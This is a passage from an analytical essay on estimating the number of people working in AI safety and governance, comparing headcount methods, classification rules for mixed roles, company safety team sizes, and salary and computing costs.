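Publications seem to offer a more reliable way to find these academics, since databases record who wrote what. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) wrote search queries for topics such as interpretability, fairness and value alignment, and adjusted them until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. This check could not detect relevant papers that the queries missed. The search was also broad. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the most common keywords. Few people who wrote such papers would appear on any list of AI safety staff.

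*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the conferences it examines accepted 34 AI safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase. Part of the increase came from the conferences growing, but AI safety's share of accepted papers also rose, from 0.5% to 6.4%. In McAleese's model, technical staff grew only fourfold over the same years, from 154 to 604.

The two can't both be good measures of the same thing. McAleese's assumption of constant staff numbers understates growth, but many of the new papers must also come from people outside the listed organisations, including machine learning researchers who have taken up a safety topic or now describe their work as safety research.

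*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers to growth in the number of active authors, with a modest recent rise in output per author. If safety research follows the same pattern, a large increase in papers means a large increase in the number of people writing them, not just more papers per researcher, whether or not AI helps write them.

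A count of authors doesn't show how much time they spend on safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses a collection of papers in which 4,564 authors (22%) contributed to more than one. That implies about 20,700 authors, of whom about 16,100 appear on a single paper. A few of these may be full-time safety researchers at the start of their careers, but most are probably students who moved on or specialists in other fields who helped with one experiment.

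Converting papers to FTEs requires knowing how many authors each paper has and how long each of them worked on it. If the 1,282 papers of 2025 had five authors each, they represent 534 FTEs at one month of work per author and 2,137 at four months. Both durations are plausible, and the two results differ by more than most published headcounts differ from each other.

Papers are better suited to comparing kinds of employer, though this has its own difficulties. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Authors at six American universities contributed to 795 of them, and authors at five AI companies to 383. The paper also gives a fractional count, in which a company that employs two of a paper's four authors gets credit for half a paper. Applying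 the safety shares it reports to its fractional totals gives roughly 430 papers for the universities and 240 for the companies. The universities produced more on either measure, which supports the complaint that lists of safety organisations leave out a great deal of academic work.

But the comparison doesn't apply to staff numbers. Companies don't publish everything, and Strauss and colleagues found signs that public research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The main database they used contains no papers from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites, but not Meta's. An engineer who works all year on product safeguards may never appear as an author.

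The paper's title can also mislead readers looking for the split between technical and governance work. Strauss and colleagues define AI governance research as technical and applied research on safety and reliability, before and after a system's release. Most of the 1,178 papers they count, on topics such as alignment and model testing, would be technical safety under the definitions that Hilton and McAleese use, so the total is a poor measure of governance work.

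Papers are a poor guide to the amount of governance work, because an official who drafts a regulation or an adviser who briefs a legislator may work for a year without publishing in a journal. Juric and colleagues found too few papers on AI governance for a ranking of journals to make sense. A split based on publications would therefore make the field look more technical than it is.

### Support roles and later figures

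Hilton's estimate of support staff shows what can go wrong when a distribution doesn't suit the quantity. For organisations with enough data in AI Watch, he calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff in 2022, then used the average ratio to estimate how many people worked in complementary roles. This gave about 800 people (770 before rounding), with an interval of 2 to 2,357.

The lower end can't be right, because two people could not run the offices, payroll and recruitment for a field of 400. It probably comes from assuming that the ratio follows a normal distribution. A normal distribution is symmetrical and has no lower limit, so if the ratios vary widely, part of the curve implies zero or even negative support staff. A lognormal distribution for the number of support staff per researcher would have avoided this. The mean is doubtful too. If AI Watch lists everyone at a broad institute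 because Rice could not tell who worked on AI, some of the "support staff" may be researchers on other subjects.

The earlier figure of 300 came from a quicker calculation that took Hilton three or four hours. McAleese reports that it used data from AI Watch and had a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. The estimate of 400 replaced it within the same year, but 80,000 Hours still gives 300 as its 2022 estimate in its current article on power-seeking AI. Using the older figure exaggerates the growth since then.

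The same article gives the current guess of a few thousand people. A second article, which 80,000 Hours reposted on the EA Forum in February 2026, gives the same figure for people working on the most important challenges from AI. Those challenges include loss of control over AI systems, but also small groups seizing power, new weapons, conflict between states and the welfare of AI systems, so the field is wider than the one Hilton measured. 80,000 Hours doesn't give a range for the new figure, show a calculation, or divide it into technical and governance work.

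Todd's guess of thousands for misalignment alone suggests a somewhat higher figure. Todd also says that many of the other main risks get less attention, so the two guesses are compatible only if misalignment accounts for much of the total.

Other websites have made the figure sound more exact than it is. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* credits 80,000 Hours with an estimate of "several thousand people" once researchers at major laboratories and universities are included. The 80,000 Hours articles give the figure as "a few thousand" and don't mention laboratories or universities when explaining it. EA Crux Project prints the figure under a table of 600 technical and 500 governance FTEs, so a reader could easily assume that the people not counted in the table are mostly technical, which may be true but is not something 80,000 Hours has said.

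## Assigning governance staff and mixed roles to a side

The most explicit rules for counting governance staff come from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. In his spring 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates worked on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He left out technical alignment, so his figures don't give a technical share. But he had to decide how to count managers, fundraisers and people with several duties, and anyone who divides the field into technical and governance work has to make the same decisions.

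### Researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe went through organisations' public websites, with some help from LinkedIn, and included people only if their profile or biography mentioned AI governance. He counted people with titles such as researcher, fellow or policy analyst as researchers, and those with titles such as government relations associate, communications director or engagement specialist as advocates. He counted people as half-time if they seemed to divide their week between AI governance and other subjects. He classified managers by what their staff did, and where necessary put half of their time on each side. He divided operations, fundraising and other support staff in proportion to each organisation's research and advocacy.

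These rules can produce quarters, as in 55.75. For example, someone who spends half her time on AI governance and manages both kinds of staff adds 0.25 to each side. The rules also include support staff, whom Hilton left out. Counting them never changes the ratio within one organisation. If six researchers and two advocates have four support staff, three are assigned to research and one to advocacy, so the ratio stays at three to one. Across a whole field the ratio can shift, because organisations with many support staff count for more.

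Green-Lowe excluded government employees because they are not supposed to advocate particular policies. He also excluded professors with no tie to a research institute, policy institute or advocacy group, most full-time students, and everyone at institutions that focus on field-building, recruiting, fundraising or conferences. He counted only people who seemed to favour some kind of active AI governance, so his count of 55.75 excludes lobbyists who want to leave AI entirely to the companies.

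Two more exclusions affect the ratio in opposite directions. Green-Lowe left out his own group's ten staff because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund it and he expected the staff to need other jobs soon. The group has since closed. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI because he thought they mainly predicted trends in AI capabilities and didn't analyse how to govern them. Counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0. These two results span nearly all of the range from 3 to 4 in which he was confident the true ratio lay.

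Job titles are a bigger source of doubt, since many researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe considered what would happen if all 200 or so researchers spent 10% of their time on advocacy and were half as effective per hour as full-time advocates. He subtracted 20 FTEs from research but added only 10 to advocacy, which left about 180 FTEs in research and 65 in advocacy, still almost three to one. This has the same flaw as Leech's discount for academics, because it leaves ten FTEs of working time out of the count. If all 20 are added to advocacy, the ratio is 2.4 to one.

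Readers can't check the individual rows, because Green-Lowe didn't publish the list. Some organisations that he considers focused on catastrophic risk prefer to look like ordinary think tanks. He thought their caution was misguided, but expected that naming people would distract from his argument. He offered to share the list privately with anyone he trusted who had a good reason to see it.

He also had a stake in the result. He wanted the field to shift money and people from research to advocacy, his own organisation's work, and he described the opening post of the series as partly a fundraiser for it. He was open about this, and it doesn't make the ratio wrong. But his title rule counts a policy analyst who drafts model bills as a researcher, although he considers drafting far more useful to advocates than most research. Counting such people as advocates would weaken his case, and outsiders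 can't tell how many there are without the list.

Most replies discussed what to do with the ratio rather than whether it was right. One reader agreed that too many people want to work behind a computer. Another thought research still mattered a great deal because the field doesn't yet have good enough answers. A former colleague at the Center for AI Policy called the estimate conservative and thought five to one was more realistic.

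Under a later post, a reader objected to Green-Lowe comparing full-time advocates with the 299 federal lobbyists he said Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed in 2024. The reader argued that outside lobbyists usually have many clients, and that firms often register anyone who does outreach on a project. Green-Lowe replied that he had meant the figure to show how many people might notice a bill, and agreed that spending would be a better measure of influence. His own count is in FTEs, while the 299 is a headcount.

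*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) applies Green-Lowe's figure of 3.6 to McAleese's 500 or so non-technical FTEs and concludes that only about a fifth of them do advocacy. Its author, who heads the think tank CeSIA, warns that his own organisation does this kind of work and that readers should discount his view accordingly. But the 3.6 comes from a different group of people. Green-Lowe counted only people in the United States and no government employees, while McAleese counted people worldwide, including 85 FTEs at the European AI Office and the British and American government institutes.

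McAleese's own table allows a more direct estimate, since the organisations he labels as advocacy have 79 of its 489 FTEs. That is 16%, or 20% if the three government bodies are excluded from the total. A fifth may therefore be about right, although combining the two counts could not have shown this.

### The same organisations in two counts

Green-Lowe did name a few organisations in the post. Three are British, and he mentioned them to argue that the ratio would be even higher if he included researchers abroad whose work applies to the United States. McAleese listed the same three, as well as Epoch AI, a few months later.

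| Organisation | Green-Lowe, spring 2025 | McAleese, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 20, governance research | 19, technical (evaluations) |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 32, governance research | 40, non-technical |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 12, governance research | 5, non-technical |
| Epoch AI | 22 staff, excluded | 5 technical, 20 non-technical |

Green-Lowe counts 64 governance researchers at these organisations and McAleese counts 65 non-technical FTEs, but the two totals cover different sets of organisations. A third of Green-Lowe's 64 are at Apollo, which McAleese puts on the technical side, and almost a third of McAleese's 65 are at Epoch, which Green-Lowe leaves out.

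The two estimates give nearly the same number of people for Apollo but classify them differently. For the Center on Long-Term Risk, they classify the work the same way, but one figure is more than twice the other. More information about staff might explain the gap in the Center's figures, but it wouldn't settle how to classify Apollo's staff.

According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started 2025 with around 30 full-time staff and ended the year with 40, including visiting positions. McAleese's 40 is therefore about the size of the whole organisation, including the office manager, the hiring specialists and a four-person team that runs its fellowships. The research team grew from 11 to 17 during the year. Green-Lowe's 32 "research positions" in the spring also look like roughly the whole staff, unless he included fellows or outside affiliates.

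Counting the fellows could make a large difference. GovAI gives two figures, 81 and 74, for the number of people who took part in its three-month fellowships in 2025. Either figure works out to about 20 FTEs over the year, half as many as GovAI's full-time staff at the end of the year. GovAI paid the fellows to do supervised research on AI governance, but a list of permanent staff would leave them out.

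Some of GovAI's research would also fall outside a narrow definition of AI safety. In 2025 its researchers compared the cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and ran a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work. Both could inform AI policy, but neither is mainly about preventing catastrophes. An estimator who counts only work on catastrophic risks would have to include just a fraction of the research team too.

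The overall totals differ more than the individual rows do. Green-Lowe found 258 FTEs in the United States alone, more than half of McAleese's worldwide figure, even though he left out government staff and Epoch. If he is roughly right, McAleese's list is missing many American governance staff, perhaps at think tanks that prefer not to present themselves as AI safety organisations. Alternatively, Green-Lowe may have used a broader definition of who works on AI governance. We can't tell which explanation is correct because one of the lists is unpublished.

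### Technical work for governance

People disagree about which side Apollo belongs on largely because technical work that serves governance doesn't fit well in a two-column table. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* presents such work as a separate career option, alongside technical alignment work and non-technical governance work. One example is engineering hardware or software that makes an international agreement enforceable.

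The column headings can determine where this work is counted. An engineer who designs a way to verify where AI chips are located does technical work, so she belongs under "technical" in a table split into "technical" and "non-technical", like McAleese's, but under "governance" in one split into "safety" and "governance". Relabeling McAleese's non-technical total as "governance" changes the definition but still leaves her out of the total.

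Reuel and colleagues sort technical AI governance into six capacities: assessing AI systems, getting access to them, verifying claims about them, securing them, turning legal requirements into technical procedures, and monitoring AI development more widely. Assessment includes the evaluations that Apollo and others run. Monitoring includes predicting future developments, which is close to what Epoch does. An estimator who followed this scheme would therefore count Epoch's forecasters as governance staff, which Green-Lowe declined to do.

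The scheme also includes machine unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model, and models that resist malicious modification. Safety researchers work on both. Reuel and colleagues include such methods only where they support governance, but an outsider may not be able to tell from a paper on unlearning whether its authors had a regulator or a developer in mind.

Some people also do both kinds of work. That paper's 33 authors include five from GovAI, but also David Bau, whose interpretability group has 12 FTEs in McAleese's technical table, and Jeffrey Ladish, whose organization, Palisade Research, has 6. Nine of the 33 give two affiliations, so someone compiling a list from staff pages could easily count them twice.

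80,000 Hours' guide to technical governance careers includes METR, Apollo, Epoch, Palisade and the Center for AI Safety. Together, these organizations have 66 FTEs in McAleese's technical table, enough to affect the split for the whole field. The guide also warns applicants that some of these jobs are less technical than they sound and may involve more writing and talking about technical subjects than building things.

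### Employer, job title, output or purpose

An estimator can assign people to a side by their employer, their job title, what they produce, or what their work is for. Most published counts combine these criteria. McAleese mainly classifies people by employer, though he splits six organisations between his tables. Green-Lowe classifies them by job title, but he also excludes whole institutions because of what they do and individuals because of what they seem to want.

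Assigning people by employer is the quickest method and the easiest for others to repeat. It works well when nearly everyone at an organisation does the same kind of work, as at a small interpretability group. At a larger or more varied organisation, it puts many people on the wrong side, and the label can depend on which project the estimator read about.

Job titles are also public and can distinguish a policy analyst from an engineer, but a "research fellow" may be a lawyer, a machine learning researcher or a three-month trainee. The phrase "AI governance" is also unreliable. Sentinella, Casovan and Jones (2025) report in *At a glance AI Governance Profession Report 2025* that 77% of organisations are already working on AI governance. They mean the work companies do to manage their own use of AI, which often has little to do with the risks Hilton or McAleese had in mind. A LinkedIn search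 for the phrase would include many people from this much larger profession.

Classifying people by their output avoids some of these problems, at least for those who publish. An estimator can read a few of each person's papers or reports and decide whether the work is technical. Mixed products are still open to dispute. Green-Lowe and a reader, for example, disagreed about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project. The reader pointed out that research had taken up most of the effort and thought this was essential to the scenario's success. Green-Lowe answered that the main report was an advocacy document, with the research on secondary pages for anyone who wanted to check it. McAleese lists all five of the project's FTEs under advocacy, which fits the main report, though they may have spent most of their hours on research.

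Some output is also hard for outside estimators to see, such as the more than 400 meetings the Center for AI Policy held with congressional staff in two years. Estimates based on output therefore favour technical work, as counts of papers do.

Sorting work by purpose fits the usual definitions best, because they define both technical safety and governance by what the work aims to do. The former colleague of Green-Lowe's who preferred the ratio of five to one wrote reports at the Center for AI Policy and seldom met congressional staff in person. This was research by title and output, but the colleague considered it advocacy because the organisation gave the reports to congressional staff at its briefings to persuade them. That seems right, but only someone who knew how the organisation used the reports could have classified the work that way. Purposes can also be mixed, or change after the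 work is finished.

### One institute counted four ways

A hypothetical institute with 20 full-time staff describes itself as a model-testing laboratory. Six research engineers test new models for dangerous capabilities, mainly so that regulators and company managers can decide whether to release them. One of them spends nearly all her time writing guidance for officials. Three research scientists develop methods for making models more honest. Two hardware engineers work on verifying the location of chips. Two research fellows forecast the growth of AI capabilities for a government department, using statistical models that they publish.

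The institute also has three policy analysts and a communications officer who writes for legislators. A programme manager runs a fellowship with equal numbers of technical and policy trainees. The director divides her week between supervising the three research scientists and briefing ministers. An office manager handles administration for the whole institute.

In this table T means technical, G means governance, and a dash means that the method gives no answer.

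| Staff | Number | Employer | Job title | Output | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineers (evaluations) | 6 | T | T | 5 T, 1 G | G |
| Research scientists (honesty) | 3 | T | T | T | T |
| Hardware engineers (chip location) | 2 | T | T | T | G |
| Research fellows (forecasting) | 2 | T | G | T | G |
| Policy analysts | 3 | T | G | G | G |
| Communications officer | 1 | T | G | G | G |
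| Programme manager (fellowship) | 1 | T | – | half each | half each |
| Director | 1 | T | – | half each | half each |
| Office manager | 1 | T | – | – | – |
| **Technical** | | 20 | 11 | 13 | 4 |
| **Governance** | | 0 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| **Technical share** | | 100% | 65% | 68% | 21% |

The employer column follows McAleese's treatment of Apollo, which counts the whole organisation as technical because it runs evaluations. Green-Lowe's treatment would put G in every row and make the technical share zero.

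The technical share is 65% when staff are sorted by title and 68% when they are sorted by output. The two figures are close partly by luck, because two differences partly offset each other. The forecasters are on the governance side by title, because Green-Lowe counts fellows as governance researchers, but on the technical side by output. The engineer who writes guidance is technical by title and governance by output. If the institute had called its forecasters data scientists, the technical share by title would have been 76% for the same work.

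Classifying staff by purpose changes the split the most, mainly because it moves all six evaluators to governance. The chip engineers and forecasters move too, leaving only the three research scientists and half each of the director and programme manager on the technical side. The evaluators' placement depends on how developers use the test results. If developers use half the results to retrain their models and half to decide on a release, three of the six evaluators' FTEs return to the technical side and the technical share rises from 21% to 37%. An outside estimator would rarely know these proportions, and the institute might not know them either.

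The communications officer clearly counts as governance only because she writes for legislators. If she publicised the scientists' papers instead, her title would still make her an advocate under Green-Lowe's rules, but her work would have more to do with the technical side. The simplest way to count the office manager is to divide her time in proportion to everyone else's, as Green-Lowe does. Under the purpose rule, this gives 4.2 technical FTEs and 15.8 governance FTEs, which add up to 20 and keep the technical share at 21%. Counting her as governance because she isn't technical would lower that share to 20%. The difference is small here but would be large at an organisation where a third of the staff work in operations.

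Talent programmes are harder to divide because they produce people. An estimator could classify their staff by what trainees work on during the programme or by where they go afterwards. GovAI found that about 60% of its fellows had settled into longer-term roles in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the rest were in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. Classifying by destination would therefore put somewhat more than half of GovAI's programme staff in governance, some on the technical side and the rest on neither, while classifying by the fellowship's subject would put them all in governance. Green-Lowe's rules would include these staff because GovAI mostly does research, but would exclude people doing the same job at a separate training organisation.

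The director's half-and-half split should be based on how she actually spends her time. Using it as a default for people whose time use is unknown can produce a larger error than classifying them by job title. If ten researchers each spend 10% of their time briefing officials, they do nine FTEs of research and one of advocacy. Classifying them by title gives ten and zero, an error of one FTE on each side, while splitting everyone in half gives five and five, an error of four.

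People with two jobs may be counted twice. In late 2025 Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's AI adviser and the chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, according to GovAI. Judging by her titles, one job is governance and the other is technical, and a list of organisations might include her under both. GovAI also lends staff, some of them part-time, to the British government's technology department and to the OECD. A headcount should include each of these people once, and in an FTE count each person's fractions should add up to no more than one. That requires a list of names, or at least a check for the same names across organisations, which nobody can do from a table of totals.

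A third column would remove much of the disagreement about the institute. Classifying its staff by purpose, but counting technical governance separately, gives 4 FTEs in technical safety, 10 in technical governance (the evaluators, chip engineers and forecasters) and 5 in other governance work, plus the office manager. Readers could then add the first two figures to get the share of staff doing technical work (74%), or use the first alone to get the share working directly on making AI systems safer (21%).

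## Counting safety staff inside AI companies

Large AI companies seldom publish the size of their safety teams, whereas small institutes usually have staff pages that outsiders can use to debate whom to count. Estimates of the same company team can differ by a factor of more than ten. McAleese's September 2025 table lists 15 technical FTEs at OpenAI. By the following spring, another account put the company's safety staff at about 200.

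### The published figures

Olson's column of March 2026 gives a more recent count than McAleese's. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Olson called the count a rough estimate and described the jobs as "safety-oriented roles".

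The table sets McAleese's rows beside the figures Mentat gives. A dash means that there is no figure.

| Company | McAleese 2025, technical FTEs | McAleese 2025, governance FTEs | Mentat 2026, safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | – |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | about 200 |
| xAI | – | – | 2 or 3 |
| **Total** | 85 | 20 | about 373 |

Mentat treats the OpenAI and xAI figures as parts of the 373, though they may come from separate reports. If they are parts of the 373, Anthropic and DeepMind together have about 170 safety staff, roughly twice the 80 in McAleese's two columns. OpenAI's figure is eight times McAleese's 25. Six months of hiring can't explain much of that difference, so the two counts probably use different definitions of safety.

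Only McAleese separates policy staff from safety researchers, and he does it loosely. Both of his governance figures are exactly 10, which looks more like a guess than a count. His table omits Anthropic's policy team, though he told a reader that he would add more of the leading companies. Mentat points out that Olson doesn't define "safety" in her count, and that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Without knowing which of these jobs she counted, nobody can divide the 373 into technical and governance staff.

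The 3.4% also depends on which employees are counted. The 11,000 include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half of them were researchers and engineers, and all the safety staff belonged to that half, the share would be 6.8%. Either figure is consistent with Olson's broader point that safety is a small part of what these companies do. But companies differ widely from this average. xAI's two or three safety staff would be a very small team even at a company with a few hundred employees.

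### What the companies mean by safety

Several kinds of work at Anthropic could count as safety. The company says it has an Interpretability team; a Frontier Red Team, which analyses what advanced models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems; and a Societal Impacts team, which does technical research on how people use AI and works closely with the Policy and Safeguards teams. An estimator has to decide whether to count all of these as safety teams, and whether to count the Policy team under governance.

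Decisions about which employees to count as safety staff could explain the whole gap between a count of 15 and a count of 200. Suppose a company has 15 people in alignment research, 25 who test models for dangerous capabilities, 60 who detect and block abuse, 80 in security and 20 in policy. Someone who counts only alignment researchers gets 15, and someone who counts all five groups gets 200, even if they agree about what every employee does. The security group is the hardest to classify, because keeping thieves from copying a powerful model reduces the risk of misuse, but any software company needs people to protect its computers.

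Some teams do safety and product work at once. Anthropic's *Alignment* says that the team develops ways to keep future models helpful, honest and harmless, and also works on the ideal persona for Claude, the company's assistant. A researcher working on the persona may be making Claude both safer and more pleasant to use, so even a record of their hours would not show how much of the work was for safety.

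*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes the same problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed the method as a safety technique, but it also makes models more useful to customers. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research.

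A company's stated purpose doesn't help identify its safety staff. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Taken literally, that makes everyone at Anthropic safety staff. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) reported that the company had more than 5,000 employees in November 2026.

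Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists the company's technical and policy goals separately, with one heading for solving the technical problems of AI safety and another for making safety a universal practice backed by law. Staff numbers for each heading would show what share of the company's safety staff does technical work, leaving aside people who work on both.

Teams also change quickly. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February, including Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. At a company with two or three safety staff, one departure removes half or a third of the team.

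People who leave AI companies may also move between technical safety and governance. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which Nolan describes as setting safety benchmarks for AI companies. Many estimators would now count him under governance.

### Profiles, papers and company statements

A full staff list with job descriptions would be the best evidence, but outsiders rarely have one. Most start by searching LinkedIn for a company's employees and counting those whose titles or descriptions mention safety, alignment or a known team.

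Counting safety staff by the job titles on their profiles misses people who have no profile or who use a general title such as "member of technical staff". It also counts content moderators and others whose safety work has little to do with advanced AI.

Profiles can also be out of date. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who took over OpenAI's Preparedness team for catastrophic risks in July 2024, announced on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had become an intern there. He had left the safety role some weeks earlier, so anyone counting from profiles in between would still have listed him as the team's head.

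Howie Lempel's short summary of safety-relevant people who had left OpenAI since the founding of Anthropic had other limits. He warned readers not to rely on it much, because LinkedIn often gives a poor idea of what someone contributed and staff often can't discuss departures in public. He also hadn't looked for new hires in the same way as departures, so the list can't show whether the team shrank.

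Job advertisements have a similar weakness. A critic of 80,000 Hours complained that its job board listed some posts at AI companies under AI safety that looked like policy lobbying or engineering support. Adding up vacancies by category would therefore count some lobbyists as technical staff, and a vacancy doesn't show how many people a team already has.

Safety staff can also be counted from the names on papers, as McAleese did for DeepMind in 2022. The study by Delaney and colleagues aimed to compare research topics and did not count people, but it shows in more detail how someone might collect the papers. They searched a preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind for work from January 2022 to July 2024. They kept papers that a company had published on its website and papers whose first author listed the company as an affiliation. The papers also had to be technical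 research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents.

Of the 80 papers found, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. None were about controlling AI systems that developers can't trust, or about the safety of several AI systems interacting.

An estimator could take these papers, list every author who works for one of the companies, and remove duplicates. The result would be too high in some ways, since it would include interns and product engineers who helped with one experiment. It would also leave out many full-time safety staff:

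- Employees who supervise a paper led by a student elsewhere disappear under the first-author rule, unless the company also puts the paper on its website.
- Delaney and colleagues excluded research on reducing risks from systems already in use, and technical work for governance, so many of the people who build safeguards or test models for regulators would be missing.
- Companies may keep results private for commercial or security reasons, or because nobody wants to spend the time writing them up.

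Secrecy affects some topics more than others. Delaney and colleagues think that interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, while some robustness research could help attackers get around a model's defences. Counts based on authorship would then overstate the size of interpretability teams relative to robustness teams. For the same reason, the lack of papers on controlling untrusted systems doesn't prove that nobody at the companies was working on it.

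The 80 papers come to about 31 a year, which represents 31 FTEs if each paper took one person-year and 93 if each took three. The higher figure is close to McAleese's 85 for the same companies. Each paper would have to take 12 person-years to account for the roughly 370 people in Olson's tally. The teams probably grew after July 2024, and many of those people also likely do work that never becomes a paper of this kind.

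Scaling up an old figure for Anthropic almost certainly gives too many safety staff. In 2023 McAleese put the company's safety team at 10 to 40 of its 164 employees, or 6% to 24%. The same share of 5,000 employees would be 300 to 1,200 people. But Nolan reports that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, and a company that grows thirtyfold while selling a product has to hire for many other jobs.

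Companies know their own staff numbers, but what they choose to publish depends on the audience. On the day of Anthropic's stock market listing, its president, Daniela Amodei, stressed the company's "safety-first" culture, according to Nolan. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic tried to present itself as a normal company in the filing for the same listing and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company that wants to recruit worried researchers has a reason to define its safety staff broadly, while one that wants to reassure investors about costs may prefer a narrower definition. Mowshowitz's ten main points from the filing cover cash, computing and control of the company, but none gives the number of safety staff.

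### From team size to cost

McAleese's 2023 figures come from an attempt to put a price on company safety teams. He multiplied the size of each team by a typical salary and then by about two, to allow for other expenses. These are the inputs and results:

| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Cost of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
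| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

Conjecture, a much smaller company, had 21 employees at the time. McAleese's total was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Multiplying the midpoints of the four team ranges (12.5, 12.5, 25 and 10 people) by the costs per person gives $30.5 million, close to the published total.

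The lower ends of the team costs add up to $12 million, and the upper ends to $73 million. The published range is narrower because it is based on the assumption that the errors for the four companies are independent. That makes it too narrow if the main uncertainty is what counts as safety.

The factor of two is a compromise between the ratios of total expenses to wages in two nonprofits' tax returns, which were 1.6 at MIRI and 3.3 at Redwood Research. McAleese estimated what it would cost to fund the company teams if they belonged to nonprofits like these, not what the companies actually spent. The Anthropic row departs from his rule, because twice $360,000 is $720,000. Using that figure would add $3 million to the total.

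Multiplying the team sizes in McAleese's 2025 table by the 2023 costs per person gives $12 million for DeepMind, $9 million for OpenAI, $24 million for Anthropic and $3 million for Conjecture, which has 10 FTEs in that table. The total rises to $48 million. Pay has probably risen too, but safety researchers' salaries are as hard to find as their headcounts. The next table therefore uses three assumed average salaries, doubles them as McAleese did, and applies them to the 85 technical FTEs at the three largest companies in his table and to Olson's 373 people.

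| Assumed average salary | 85 people | 373 people |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $51 million | $224 million |
| $500,000 | $85 million | $373 million |
| $1 million | $170 million | $746 million |

The highest result, in the bottom right corner, is nearly 15 times the lowest. It is unlikely because a count as high as 373 probably includes policy and abuse-prevention staff, who tend to earn less than senior researchers and so should bring down the average salary.

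Salaries also leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary at a company that grows quickly. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen towards $1 trillion nine days later. If an estimate included shares, the cost of the same team could change by a third or more depending on which day that month was used to value them.

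### The missing computing costs

McAleese thought his estimate was probably too low because companies like OpenAI spend much more on computing than nonprofits do. He assumed that payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add about 30% to a salary, so an Anthropic researcher on $360,000 costs $468,000 to employ. His table allows $600,000 per researcher, which leaves only $132,000 a year for office space, travel, events and all the researcher's experiments, including the computing they require.

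Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) helps fill this gap. It proposes three measures for the public to follow: how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing. The number of safety staff isn't among them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July.

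Converting the 6% into dollars requires knowing how much Anthropic spends on computing for research, as opposed to serving customers. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company expects its payments to SpaceX, one of its computing suppliers, to reach $3.1 billion a month. If only a tenth of that went to research and development, and 6% of that research computing went to safety, safety computing from this one supplier would cost about $223 million a year. All 373 people in Olson's tally would cost about the same at $600,000 each.

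This is only an illustration, since the tenth is a guess, one week in July may not be typical, and either company can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice. Still, few plausible numbers would make computing a minor cost.

The much larger totals in news about the filing are unsuitable for this calculation because they cover several years and all of the company's work. Fried cites $637 billion in computing commitments and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. Six percent of either is tens of billions of dollars, far more than Anthropic could have spent on safety in a year.

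The 6% also isn't directly comparable to Olson's 3.4%, because it is a share of research computing at one company, while Olson's figure is a share of all employees at four. A team that trains large models for its experiments will have a bigger share of the computing than of the staff, while a policy team will use almost no computing.

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. They could check which projects the company counts as safety when it calculates the 6%. For the period in July, EconoTimes also reports that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing. If safety teams hand over more of their experiments to AI, their computing bill will rise even if their headcount stays the same, and a formula that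 starts from salaries will leave out more of the cost.

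## Counting the budgets and staff of government institutes
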